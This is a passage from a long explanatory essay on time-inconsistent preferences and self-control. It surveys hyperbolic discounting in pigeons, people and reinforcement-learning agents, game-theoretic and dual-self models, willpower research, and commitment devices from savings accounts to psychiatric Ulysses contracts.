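At first the bird should watch the blackberries, partly because they may well ripen early. Each day without ripe fruit reduces the chance of early ripening, and the loss is greater for the more valuable fruit. Meanwhile the raspberries are nearly due, so the bird should switch to them between days 5 and 6.

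This looks like hyperbolic discounting, but the switch is good for the bird, and it would gain nothing by preventing itself from switching. Dasgupta and Maskin offer an evolutionary explanation for why some pigeons do commit themselves. In their account, a bird can judge how much food is coming and roughly when, but not the odds that it will come early, so it has evolved an urge to switch that suits the usual odds. In a laboratory where food never comes early, this urge leads to a mistake, and a bird that meets the same choice many times can learn to block the switch. That fits the finding that pigeons rarely peck the blocking key at first.

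The explanation requires the later reward to have a reasonable chance of coming early too. If only the sooner reward has that chance, waiting for it in vain makes it less attractive, and the reversal need not occur. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that a proper test would examine the choices a species actually faces. They are also puzzled that evolution has not produced a way to turn off the urge once the bird has evidence that it is harmful.

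### The appeal of certainty

In 2008 Halevy proposed that the present is special because it is certain. Suppose a promised payment has a 1 percent chance per week of falling through. A choice between $100 now and $110 in four weeks is then a choice between a sure $100 and a 96 percent chance of $110. If both payments are 26 weeks further away, the chances are 77 and 74 percent. Many people take the sure $100 in the first case and the $110 in the second, because they give certainty extra weight. After 26 weeks the $100 has become certain, so they switch to it. Waiting has taught them nothing about the hazard, which is known and constant.

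An experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma (1995) supports this. When payment was certain, 82 percent of people chose 100 guilders now over 110 in four weeks, but only 37 percent chose the 100 when both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks. When each payment had only a 50 percent chance of being made, the figures were 39 and 33 percent. Uncertainty removed most of the advantage of immediate payment, which is hard to explain by impatience alone.

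Saito (2011), in *Strotz Meets Allais*, showed that part of Halevy's mathematical claim was wrong. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2019), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, later gave a full account of how extra weight on certainty corresponds to present bias. The theory explains reversals by dropping expected utility, so it doesn't show that they are rational by the usual standard. Someone who weighted the same risks in proportion to their probability would choose the $110 both times.

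### Hyperbolic learning agents

Sozou's averaging later gave computer scientists a way to build programs that discount hyperbolically. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many such programs estimate a Q-value for each action, the total discounted reward expected to follow it. Exponential discounting makes Q-values easy to learn because each one equals the next reward plus δ times the Q-value one step later. Hyperbolic discounting has no single δ, so this equation doesn't hold.

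Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, got around the problem by learning many exponential Q-values at once, each with its own δ. For k = 1, the hyperbolic curve is the plain average of δ^t over every δ between 0 and 1:

∫ δ^t dδ = 1/(1 + t).

Averaging the Q-values in the same way gives a hyperbolic Q-value. Other values of k need a weighted average, and in practice a limited number of δs gives a good approximation.

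They first tested this in a simple environment called Pathworld, where the program chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path number i gives a reward of i but takes i² steps, and each episode has its own hidden hazard. With the right k, the program's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best single-δ program they compared. The advantage nearly disappeared when they drew hazards from a uniform distribution instead (0.235 against 0.266). Pathworld tests only the discount curve, not preference reversals, because the program chooses only once.

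Fedus and colleagues tested a hyperbolic version of Rainbow, a strong reinforcement learning program, on 19 Atari games, and it beat the original on 14. Another version did nearly as well. It also learned Q-values, which are estimates of future reward, for many discount rates, but it chose its actions using the Q-values for a single exponential rate. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from learning over several time horizons and that hyperbolic choice added little.

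Their program also restarted the same curve at every step, like the man who doesn't update. Schultheis and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the best policy for a hyperbolic discounter has to depend on how much time has passed. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) built a version that tracks elapsed time, and it outperformed the earlier method on Atari games. With k = 1, its discount factor is 1/2 for the first step of delay, 2/3 for the second and 10/11 for the tenth, the same factors that Bayesian updating gives. On Tuesday, it would value the 30 at two-thirds, or 20, so it would wait too.

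## How do economists model the conflict between selves?

Some conflicts remain however much a person learns, because the person on Tuesday wants something different from the person on Monday. Economists model these conflicts in two ways. In one, a person's successive selves are players in a game who move in turn, and each can predict what the next will do but can't control it. In the other, a far-sighted self and a short-sighted self exist at the same time, and restraint lowers the person's utility. The two approaches often predict the same behaviour, but they differ on how much people would pay to have a temptation removed if they expect to resist it anyway.

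### Solving the game from its last move

In Phelps and Pollak's model, each generation decides how much to save but can't control what its heirs do with the money. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied the same idea to one person, modeling a life of T periods as a game with T players, one self for each period. Each self applies β–δ discounting from its own period, so it gives that period extra weight.

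A sophisticated person can solve this game backwards. The last self has no successors, so its choice is easy to predict. The second-to-last self takes that choice as given and chooses what suits it best, and so on back to the present. Game theorists call the result a subgame perfect equilibrium.

In Laibson's model, a consumer can hold cash or an asset that takes one period to sell. Today's self can limit what tomorrow's self spends by leaving it little cash. But wages arrive as cash, and no earlier self can lock them away, so the model predicts that spending will follow income. Laibson suggested that financial innovation may have caused the decline in American saving rates by making assets easier to cash in.

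### Four films and a report

O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) uses a smaller game. A cinema shows a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next week, a great one the week after and a Johnny Depp film in week 4, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 respectively. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, a person counts anything in the future at half its value, however far off it is.

Suppose she must give up one of these Saturdays to write a report. Its benefit comes later and is the same whichever week she picks, so she only has to compare the films she would miss. If she is sophisticated, she reasons backwards:

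- In week 4 she would have to write it and miss the 13.
- In week 3 writing would cost her 8. Waiting would cost 13 a week later, which feels like 6.5, so she would wait.
- In week 2 writing would cost her 5. Waiting would mean week 4, which again feels like 6.5, so she would write.
- In week 1 writing costs her 3. Waiting means week 2, which feels like 2.5, so she waits.

A person who correctly predicts her later choices writes the report in week 2. A naive person with the same preferences keeps putting it off. In week 1 she wrongly expects to write it in week 2. When week 2 comes, missing that week's film feels like a loss of 5, while missing the great film a week later feels like a loss of only 4, so she waits. In week 3 missing the great film feels like a loss of 8 and missing the Depp film a week later feels like a loss of 6.5, so she waits again and ends up missing the Depp film.

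Now suppose she has no report to write, but has a coupon for one film and can't afford another. If she is sophisticated, she knows that in week 3 she would take the 8, because the 13 would feel like 6.5. In week 2 she would therefore be choosing between the 5 and the 8, which would feel like 4, so she would take the 5. In week 1 she is then choosing between 3 now and 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, so she sees the mediocre film. If she is naive, she expects to hold out for the Depp film, so she passes up the first two films, but in week 3 she gives in and takes the 8.

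| | Time-consistent (β = 1) | Naive (β = 1/2) | Sophisticated (β = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the report | Week 1, misses 3 | Week 4, misses 13 | Week 2, misses 5 |
| Uses the coupon | Week 4, sees 13 | Week 3, sees 8 | Week 1, sees 3 |

Foresight leaves her 8 better off in the first case and 5 worse off in the second. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in one-off tasks like these, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same β. The sophisticated person is rightly pessimistic about her later selves, so waiting looks less attractive to her. That helps if she would otherwise delay too long, but hurts if she is already prone to act too soon.

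The damage can be large even if the bias is small. Suppose β = 0.9 and a chore has a cost that starts at 1 and grows by 10 percent a week, with a deadline in week 26. Next week's cost feels like 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of today's, so the naive person puts the chore off every week and does it in week 26 at a cost of 10.8. The sophisticated person would accept one week's delay but not two, and does the chore in week 2. If the numbers are instead the values of a reward, the naive person waits until week 25 and gets 9.8. The sophisticated person foresees that she would take the reward in week 25, so she would take it in week 24, and so on back to week 1, when she takes it and gets 1.

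Foresight can also make a present-biased person do a chore too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student can write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she takes a full day over it on Saturday or Sunday. She will also miss televised sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. Saturday gives the highest net value, 18 − 8 = 10. But a sophisticated student with β = 1/2 foresees that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday.

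For people between these two extremes, small differences in what they expect can change the model's predictions. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, works out the report example for someone whose β is 0.5 but who expects it to be higher in future. If she expects 0.61, she writes the report in week 2. At 0.62 she writes it in week 1, as a time-consistent person would, and at 0.63 she puts it off until week 4. It is hard to believe that anyone's behaviour depends on such small differences. Sarver suggests that some of the model's odd results come from its fixed deadline and lack of uncertainty. But removing the deadline creates another problem, because the game can then have many equilibria, including some in which each self behaves well for fear of starting a relapse.

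### What an observer gets wrong

The student who writes her paper on Friday night might look unusually patient. More generally, anyone who infers people's wishes from their choices will make mistakes if she assumes they are time-consistent. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a program to avoid such mistakes and tested it on characters who walk around a small map looking for lunch.

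In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to another branch of the shop that was closer to where she started, and if she had simply wanted the cafe, she would have kept walking. Naive hyperbolic discounting explains her route. She preferred the cafe from a distance and didn't foresee that she would prefer the doughnuts once she was next to them. Beth, who has similar preferences but is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop.

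Given a route, the program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, discount rates, beliefs and degrees of foresight. In one test, a character chose doughnuts twice and took Beth's detour to the cafe once. A version of the program that assumed time-consistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could account for the detour only as a random error. The full version gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent agreed that she preferred the cafe.

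That is barely more than half, and the characters are fictional, so the human verdicts can't show what anyone really wanted. When a separate group of people saw only one walk and didn't know what the character believed, explanations such as "she didn't know about the closer branch" did better than explanations based on temptation. Evans and colleagues also define what a character prefers by her satisfaction without discounting. O'Donoghue and Rabin use a similar long-run standard to measure losses. This standard is reasonable for choosing where to have lunch, but it makes one self's preference count by definition.

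### A planner and many doers

In an article for Chicago Booth, Richard Thaler connects his work on self-control with a puzzle about his dinner guests, who were happy when he took away a bowl of cashews. They could have stopped eating at any time, so according to standard economics, losing the option to eat more should not have pleased them. Shefrin and Thaler explained this by describing each guest as both a planner and a doer.

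The doer in charge of each period maximises only that period's satisfaction, and if left alone would spend everything it could reach. The planner consumes nothing itself and maximises a function of all the doers' satisfactions over a lifetime, so it wants to leave something for later doers. It can restrain the current doer through willpower, for instance by making it feel guilty about spending. It can also change the doer's incentives, as an alcoholic does by taking a drug that will make him sick if he drinks. Or it can impose a rule that limits the doer's options, such as a pension plan or a ban on borrowing.

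These methods have different drawbacks. Guilt lets the doer respond to circumstances, but makes spending less enjoyable. A rule avoids the guilt, but a simple rule will sometimes forbid spending that the planner would have approved. Shefrin and Thaler could therefore explain why someone who was capable of saving on her own would still use a pension plan.

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, turned this into a more general theory with an explicit price for willpower. Their long-run self gets the same satisfaction from each period as the short-run self in charge of it, but also cares about later periods. At the start of each period it can change what the short-run self wants, at a cost to both, and the short-run self then acts. In the simplest version,

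cost of self-control = γ × (best satisfaction available now − satisfaction now from the option chosen),

where γ measures how hard restraint is.

Suppose the man choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday has a long-run self that doesn't discount. If γ = 1, waiting on Tuesday is worth 30 − 16 = 14, which is less than 16, so he takes the 16. On Monday neither reward is available, so his short-run self doesn't object to ruling out the 16, and doing so takes no willpower. He shows the standard preference reversal even though neither self applies a β to the future.

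If γ = 1/2, waiting on Tuesday is worth 30 − 8 = 22, so he resists. On Monday he would still give up as much as 8 to have the 16 removed as an option, because that would save him the effort of resisting it. A sophisticated β–δ discounter who expected to wait on Tuesday would give up nothing for this, since it wouldn't change what he did.

Fudenberg and Levine also consider a self-control cost that grows faster than the satisfaction given up. They introduce it to explain experiments in which people find temptation harder to resist while doing another mental task. If remembering a long number already uses some of the capacity needed for self-control, each further bit of restraint becomes harder.

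Such a cost has the strange consequence that adding an option to a menu can change what a person chooses, even if she doesn't choose the added option. Suppose a diner's long-run self values fruit at 10, a small slice of cake at 5 and a large slice at 0. Their immediate pleasures are 0, 2 and 3, and the cost of self-control is the square of the immediate pleasure she gives up. If the menu has only fruit and the small slice, fruit is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the small slice 5, so she chooses fruit. If the menu also has the large slice, fruit is worth 10 − 9 = 1 and the small slice 5 − 1 = 4, so she chooses the small slice.

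### One person who finds temptation costly

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, reach a similar formula without dividing the person at all. They start from her preferences among menus, meaning the sets of options from which she will choose later. Someone who expects to order salad may still prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve cake. As Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, explain, she acts as if each option had two values, u for how much she would like to be committed to it and v for how tempting it is. A menu is worth

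(the highest u + v on the menu) − (the highest v on the menu).

Suppose that salad has u = 10 and v = 0, while cake has u = 4 and v = 5. A menu with only salad is worth 10, and a menu with only cake is worth 4 + 5 − 5 = 4. If both are available, she chooses salad, because its u + v is 10 and cake's is 9, but the menu is worth only 10 − 5 = 5. This is 5 less than the menu with only salad, because she has to resist the cake. If the cake's v were 8, she would eat it, because its u + v would be 12, and the menu would be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as cake alone.

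Ahn and colleagues add naivety by letting her misjudge how strong the temptation will be. If she expects the cake's v to be 5 and it turns out to be 8, she goes to the restaurant expecting to eat a mildly unpleasant salad but eats the cake instead.

In this model her preferences don't change between the morning and lunch. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, therefore call the model time-consistent, although it accounts for the same reversals as models with conflicting selves. It also avoids the question of which self should prevail, because there is only one, and it implies that removing the cake helps her even if she would never have ordered it. But this result depends on how the formula treats pleasure. When cake is the only option, v cancels out, so the enjoyment of giving in adds nothing to her welfare, which she might accept in the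 morning but dispute while eating.

The best test is whether people choose to avoid temptations they expect to resist. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Séverine Toussaert (2018), who recorded people's preferences among menus and their later choices, and found evidence for Gul and Pesendorfer's account. Her evidence counts against a pure β–δ game, in which temptation matters only if someone will give in to it. It doesn't distinguish Gul and Pesendorfer's single-self model from Fudenberg and Levine's dual-self model, because the simplest version of the dual-self model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms.

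Ainslie objects to any permanent division between a planner and a doer. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (2012), he points out that the same motive can play both parts. A man who starts an affair acts as a doer with respect to his long-term relationships, but to carry it on he also has to plan and to control shorter-lived urges such as panic. If planning and doing required different abilities or information, one motive could not do both.

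### Are there two systems in the brain?

Fudenberg and Levine argued that their two selves fit the structure of the brain better than a game with a new self in every period. They cited a 2004 brain-imaging study by Samuel McClure, Laibson and two colleagues, in which people chose between gift vouchers available on different dates. Some regions associated with reward, many of them in the evolutionarily older limbic system, were more active when one voucher was available immediately. Parts of the prefrontal cortex responded to choices at all delays. McClure and colleagues identified the first set of regions with β and the second with δ.

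In 2007 they replaced the single jump at "now" with two exponential curves, one steep and one shallow:

V = A × [w × β^t + (1 − w) × δ^t],

where w is the weight on the impatient system and β is now that system's discount factor for each unit of delay. This is a mixture of exponentials, like the ones that Sozou averaged, so the overall discount rate falls with delay. A good fit to people's choices therefore can't show that there are two systems, because a single system with a hyperbolic curve could produce much the same choices.

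The imaging evidence has a similar weakness. An immediate voucher is usually worth more to people than a delayed one, so a single system that registered value would also respond more strongly to the immediate one. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this in 2007 by estimating each person's discount curve from choices about money and comparing it with activity in the same reward regions. If these regions belonged to a specially impatient system, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than the person's choices implied, but it fell at about the same rate. Ainslie cites a later study by Alex Pine and colleagues with a similar result. He is not neutral, since his own theory has all motives competing in a single "marketplace". But the pigeon evidence also supports his view, because pigeons have no prefrontal cortex and some still learned to block a temptation.

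The prefrontal cortex seems to help people wait. When Bernd Figner and colleagues disrupted part of it with magnetic pulses in 2010, people chose smaller-sooner rewards more often, although they valued the rewards the same as before. This suggests that people value rewards with a single system and that a separate process affects whether they act on those values. But Todd Hare and colleagues found signs that prefrontal activity changes the values themselves. Either way, the evidence doesn't support a patient self and an impatient self with separate discount rates in separate parts of the brain. The dual-self model doesn't require two such selves, since Fudenberg and Levine say it can equally describe one self made up of two interacting subsystems.

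Some neuroscientists propose a third possibility, that long repetition turns addictive behaviour into a response to cues that no longer depends on what the person values. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, doubt that this explains most bad habits. A driver who sets off for her old office by mistake turns round when she notices, whereas a relapsing smoker knows she is going to buy cigarettes and carries on. Smokers are also more likely to abstain when paid a small amount for each day without cigarettes, which would be surprising if they had stopped weighing outcomes.

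### Does willpower run out?

If self-control takes effort, it may draw on a limited supply of willpower. Roy Baumeister, Mark Muraven and their colleagues found that people gave up sooner on a demanding task if they had just done another one. They called this effect ego depletion and compared willpower to a muscle that tires. Several economists adopted the idea, including Fudenberg and Levine, whose later work models willpower as a stock that falls with use.

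In 2006 Muraven himself found a problem with the muscle model. People who only expected a demanding task showed the same drop in self-control as people who had already done one, even though they had used nothing up. They seemed to be saving their effort. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues reported a replication by 23 laboratories that found an average effect close to zero. Researchers still argue about whether the replications used the right tasks, but if depletion exists, it is probably much smaller than the early studies suggested.

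This is a problem for models with a stock of willpower, but not for Fudenberg and Levine's original one. In that model, the utility a person loses by showing restraint on Tuesday depends on Tuesday's options, and Fudenberg and Levine explicitly ruled out any effect of earlier restraint.

### Suppressing an urge and resolving against it

Ainslie thinks research on depletion studied only one of two things people mean by willpower. He calls this one suppression, which means keeping attention off a temptation or refusing to reconsider a decision. Children in Walter Mischel's experiments did this when they avoided looking at a marshmallow so they could get two later. The other is resolve, in which a person looks straight at the temptation and still refuses it because she believes more than this one choice is at stake.

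Ainslie compares the two to ways a legislative minority can save an unpopular measure. The minority can use its control of the floor to avoid recognising opponents, or it can attach the measure to a larger, more popular bill. The first method works only while the minority holds the floor. Suppression is similarly unstable, since a person can always ask herself whether it is still worth the trouble. It also takes effort because it keeps her from thinking about more interesting things.

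Resolve doesn't fit easily into models of costly self-control. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, refusing a cigarette is harder the more tempting it is compared with the alternative, so a strong temptation should always be hard to resist. Ainslie objects that people who are certain they won't give in often find it easy. Reuven Dar and colleagues found that Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath had little urge to smoke that day but strong urges on other days. Flight attendants reported much the same about flights, during which their airline forbids smoking. The comparison suggests that certainty makes abstaining easier, whether it comes from a person's own rule or someone else's.

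## How do people bind their future selves, and does it work?

Many people choose to bind themselves by removing or penalising a later self's options in advance. A tool for doing this is called a commitment device. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, gives the example of American Christmas savings accounts, which protected customers' money from their own spending. Customers agreed to make a deposit every week until November, and some accepted less interest than an ordinary account paid.

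Schelling first studied commitment as a bargaining tactic. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, recounts an example from a 1956 essay, in which a man wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller gains nothing by holding out. A smoker can make a similar bet with a friend to change her own behaviour next week rather than someone else's. Schelling, who was trying to quit smoking himself, ends a 1980 essay by admitting that he relapsed in mid-January and quit again at the start of February.

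### Five kinds of device

The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The social theorist Jon Elster made him the emblem of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Elster argued that a decision alone doesn't bind anyone, and that a person has to set up something in the outside world that will act on her later. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he says that people remove options, make them harder or more expensive to choose, delay them, or keep themselves from knowing about them. A fifth method is to hand control to someone else. The examples below come from Schelling's *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (1984).

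| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the option | Keep no liquor in the house | The shop may still be open |
| Put a price on it | Owe $100 to a politician you despise for each cigarette | The later self may pay |
| Delay it | Allow a cigarette only after 24 hours' notice | The urge may outlast the delay |
| Avoid the cue | Shop for food right after breakfast | Cues turn up unexpectedly |
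| Hand over control | Let a friend hold your car keys | The friend may give in |

Ulysses used several of these methods at once. The ropes kept him from steering, and he had ordered his crew to tie him tighter if he begged to be released. He also blocked their ears with wax so they wouldn't be tempted.

The right commitment device depends partly on how quickly a temptation leads to action. Someone who scratches in her sleep needs mittens, because neither a fine nor a delay would stop her. A delay can help a drinker, who has perhaps an hour to change her mind if she keeps no alcohol at home.

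Requiring advance notice can work without ruling out either option. The man choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday starts to prefer the 16 only about three and a half hours before it is due. If he had to request it four hours in advance, he would still prefer the 30 and would not ask. But if he learned on Monday that he would urgently need the 16, he could still request it.

Schelling describes smokers who use a version of this, letting themselves smoke only three hours after deciding to. They rarely start the wait, and when they do, they almost always change their minds before it ends. Nobody else enforces the wait and they could ignore it, so it is closer to a personal rule than to a lock.

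### Do self-imposed deadlines help?

Deadlines are the best-known test of whether people can bind themselves well. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2001) describes a course at MIT in which 28 students chose their own deadlines for three papers. Students lost 1 percent of the grade for each day a paper was late. They received no feedback before the end of the course, so handing in a paper early gained them nothing. A student who trusted herself would have chosen the last day of class for all three papers, but only eight students did.

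In a second course, one randomly chosen group set its own deadlines and another was given evenly spaced ones. The group with evenly spaced deadlines got better grades on the papers, averaging 88.8 against 85.7. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate but don't set the best deadlines for themselves.

They then paid 60 people to proofread three meaningless texts, each with 100 errors. Participants earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. People with evenly spaced deadlines found 136 errors on average. Those who set their own found 104, and those with only a final deadline found 70.

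This last experiment was the main evidence that self-imposed deadlines work better than none, but its result did not replicate. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (2024) repeated it with 120 people and twice the pay. Deadlines made almost no difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. *Psychological Science* published the original study in 2002 and the replication in July 2026.

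The replicators also found oddities in the original data. Everyone in the original experiment had submitted all three texts, but 51 of the 120 people in the new one never submitted even the first. The replicators calculated that many of the original participants should have lost money, yet the article reported positive earnings. People who said they had spent longer on a text had not found more errors, once the replicators allowed for the type of deadline. The replicators did not repeat the two classroom studies because they thought it virtually impossible to do so.

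People's willingness to set deadlines did replicate. Of the 40 people who could choose, 37 set themselves deadlines for the first two texts. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, also found that many students wanted binding deadlines but did no better with them. Unfinished work earned nothing, and late work was not accepted. But the deadlines still left every self before the last one free to wait, and students put off starting until the deadline was close, then found the task harder than they had expected.

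### Savings, smoking and future raises

Locking money away has a better record. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered a new account to 710 randomly chosen clients. Those who opened one set a date or a target amount, and the bank refused withdrawals until they reached it. The account paid no extra interest, yet 202 of the 710 opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open one, as the theory of present bias predicts.

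After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the clients offered the account than in a control group. This comparison includes the people who turned the offer down, so it doesn't merely reflect the habits of keen savers. But the increase is relative to clients' initial savings, so it could be a small sum for someone who had saved little.

Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested a harsher device, also in the Philippines. Smokers deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11 percent of those offered this contract accepted. But the group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months. If the whole effect came from those who signed, the contract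 raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

Schelling had guessed that most smokers would vote to put cigarettes reliably out of their own reach. Supposing that 30 million Americans wanted to quit, he estimated that a painless and certain method would be worth at least $100 billion to them in savings on cigarettes alone. Few smokers took up the Philippine contract, which suggests that far fewer people will risk their own money on quitting than say they want to quit. This doesn't refute Schelling, because the contract was neither painless nor certain.

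The most popular scheme is barely binding. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi (2004) offered employees a plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which they agreed to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. At the first company to try it, 78 percent of those offered the plan joined, though most had just declined to start saving more right away. Four-fifths of those who joined were still in the plan after the fourth pay rise. Over 40 months, the saving rate of those who joined rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay.

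The plan asked employees to decide while the sacrifice was still distant, and their take-home pay never had to fall. Once they had joined, inertia helped keep them saving, because they had to act to stop. They could leave at any time, so the plan did not work by removing options. Thaler and Benartzi did not assign employees to the plan at random, which makes it harder to tell how much of the increase in saving it caused.

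### Why few people sign up

The economist Frank Schilbach explains in an MIT lecture that agreeing to pay a friend $100 for missing a deadline makes sense only for someone who has a self-control problem and is at least partly aware of it. If such people are common, we might expect many more commitment contracts than we see.

Laibson (2015) showed that the β–δ model of present bias can itself explain why people rarely bind their future selves. In the model, demand for commitment nearly disappears when commitment costs something, people underestimate their present bias, and they are unsure what will suit them later.

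If the man with the 16 and the 30 is sure he would otherwise take the 16, a device that stops him is worth 2 to him on Monday. If he thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that he will give in, the device is worth only 0.4 to him, even if giving in is actually certain.

Now suppose he correctly predicts that he will give in, but there might be an emergency on Tuesday that would make the 16 worth 40. On Monday, that 40 is worth 20 to him, so he would lose 10 if he were unable to take it. If the chance of an emergency is above one in six, the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, and he should refuse the device even if it is free.

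People can also choose commitment devices that are too weak. Suppose someone will choose on Tuesday between 16 right away and 30 later, and sets himself a penalty of 2 for taking the 16. He expects the 30 to feel worth 15 on Tuesday, more than the 14 left after the penalty. But if he is more impatient than he expects and the 30 feels worth only 10, he takes the 16 and pays the penalty, which leaves him with 2 less than he would have had without the contract.

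Anett John (2020) offered people in the Philippines a savings plan with regular instalments and let them choose their own penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose substantially, but 55 percent of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. The people who seemed most aware of their own present bias were less likely to sign up, perhaps because they realised the penalties wouldn't be enough to keep them saving.

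Even choosing a commitment contract may not show that a person wants to be bound. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered gym members some contracts that penalised them for going too seldom and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. It is hard to see why one person would need both. Some may have accepted because they were unsure what the contracts were worth, or were reluctant to refuse the researchers' offer.

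When Carrera and colleagues made people more aware of their own time inconsistency, demand for commitment contracts fell, although people who understand their inconsistency should want commitment more than those who don't. But in Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's experiment with tedious work, students with more present bias were more likely to want a commitment device. Some demand therefore seems genuine, but take-up alone is poor evidence of how many people have a self-control problem or understand it.

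### Which self should a friend obey?

Someone who hands control to a friend also gives that friend the difficult job of deciding which self to obey. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. This is fairly easy in Homer's story, because Ulysses warned the crew that he would beg, and they would all die if they obeyed him.

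Schelling invented another easy case. A man will suffer intense pain for 30 minutes, but after the first five he can stop it by pressing a button. If he does, the process starts again the next day, and so on until he endures the full 30 minutes without a break. He may never manage it, since on any given day the button spares him 25 minutes of agony. But after six days of pressing it, he has suffered for 30 minutes and is no closer to the end. Schelling thinks a friend should disconnect the button and that the man would be grateful.

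In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Schelling became less sure that later gratitude justifies restraining someone. He recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab understands that this may save his life, but begs them not to do it. At first Schelling thought the sailors were plainly right, because in Ahab's place he would thank them afterwards. Then he wondered what the thanks would prove, since a man who gives thanks afterwards or agrees to the iron beforehand is not in pain when he does so.

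Schelling concludes that he can't weigh an hour of agony against years of life any better within one person than between two. He still sides with the Ahab who wants to live, but admits that he didn't reach this choice by calculation.

Schelling reports in a footnote Elster's test for choosing between the selves. Usually only one self plans ahead to restrain the other. For example, a sober man pours away his whisky, but when drunk he rarely plots against his sober self. Elster takes this difference as a reason to treat the self that plans ahead as the authentic one.

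Being able to bind a later self doesn't show that the earlier self's preference is better. As a boy, Schelling wanted to toughen himself like the Antarctic explorer Admiral Byrd, so he went to bed with one blanket too few. He woke up freezing and resolved to put the blanket back the next evening. But by then he was warm and dreaming of Antarctica again, so he left it off. The warm boy got his way because he was in charge at bedtime. A person with anorexia may also plan carefully against her own hunger, but few of us would treat her planning as a reason to take her side.

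Daniel Klein argues instead, in *Go ahead and let him try* (1992), that outsiders should mostly stay out of these conflicts. He appeals to people's dignity, what they learn from their own mistakes, and the harm that well-meant interference can do. His argument is persuasive when someone breaks a diet, but less so when the mistake is fatal or the person asked for the interference.

### Should courts enforce promises to oneself?

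Courts have more power than friends to enforce a commitment, but less information about the person who made it. In 1982, Schelling described American law as allowing a person to make a binding promise to someone else but not to herself. She could agree to pay a weight-loss clinic only if it kept her until she reached her target, but the clinic couldn't stop her from leaving.

Schelling thought this left a gap, and imagined ways to fill it. A person might grant the police a permanent warrant to search her house for cigarettes, or offer a reward to anyone who caught her smoking. He also saw dangers. The wrong self might be the first to make a binding commitment. A smoker might learn that she was dying of something else and reasonably want her cigarettes back. People might also be pressured into "voluntary" promises. Schelling cites a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman convicted of welfare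 fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to be sterilised. He favoured cautious experiments, and thought the risks were smallest when the government didn't have to enforce the commitments.

Elster came to doubt the common view that a constitution is a way for a nation to bind itself. The second chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who compared kings who tell their judges to ignore unlawful royal commands to Ulysses instructing his crew. Elster had once been sympathetic to the comparison, but later thought that people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind others, such as political opponents and later generations. The same doubt arises for one person if her later self has values of its own, because that self may feel controlled by someone else.

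### Psychiatric Ulysses contracts

This problem is most serious in psychiatry. A woman with bipolar disorder may know from experience that when she becomes manic, she stops sleeping, spends her savings and insists that she has never felt better. While she is well, she can write a directive that lists these early signs and asks her doctors to admit or treat her when she shows them, even if she refuses. This is called a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive. It is meant to override a decision the patient expresses, whereas an ordinary advance directive guides doctors when she can't express one.

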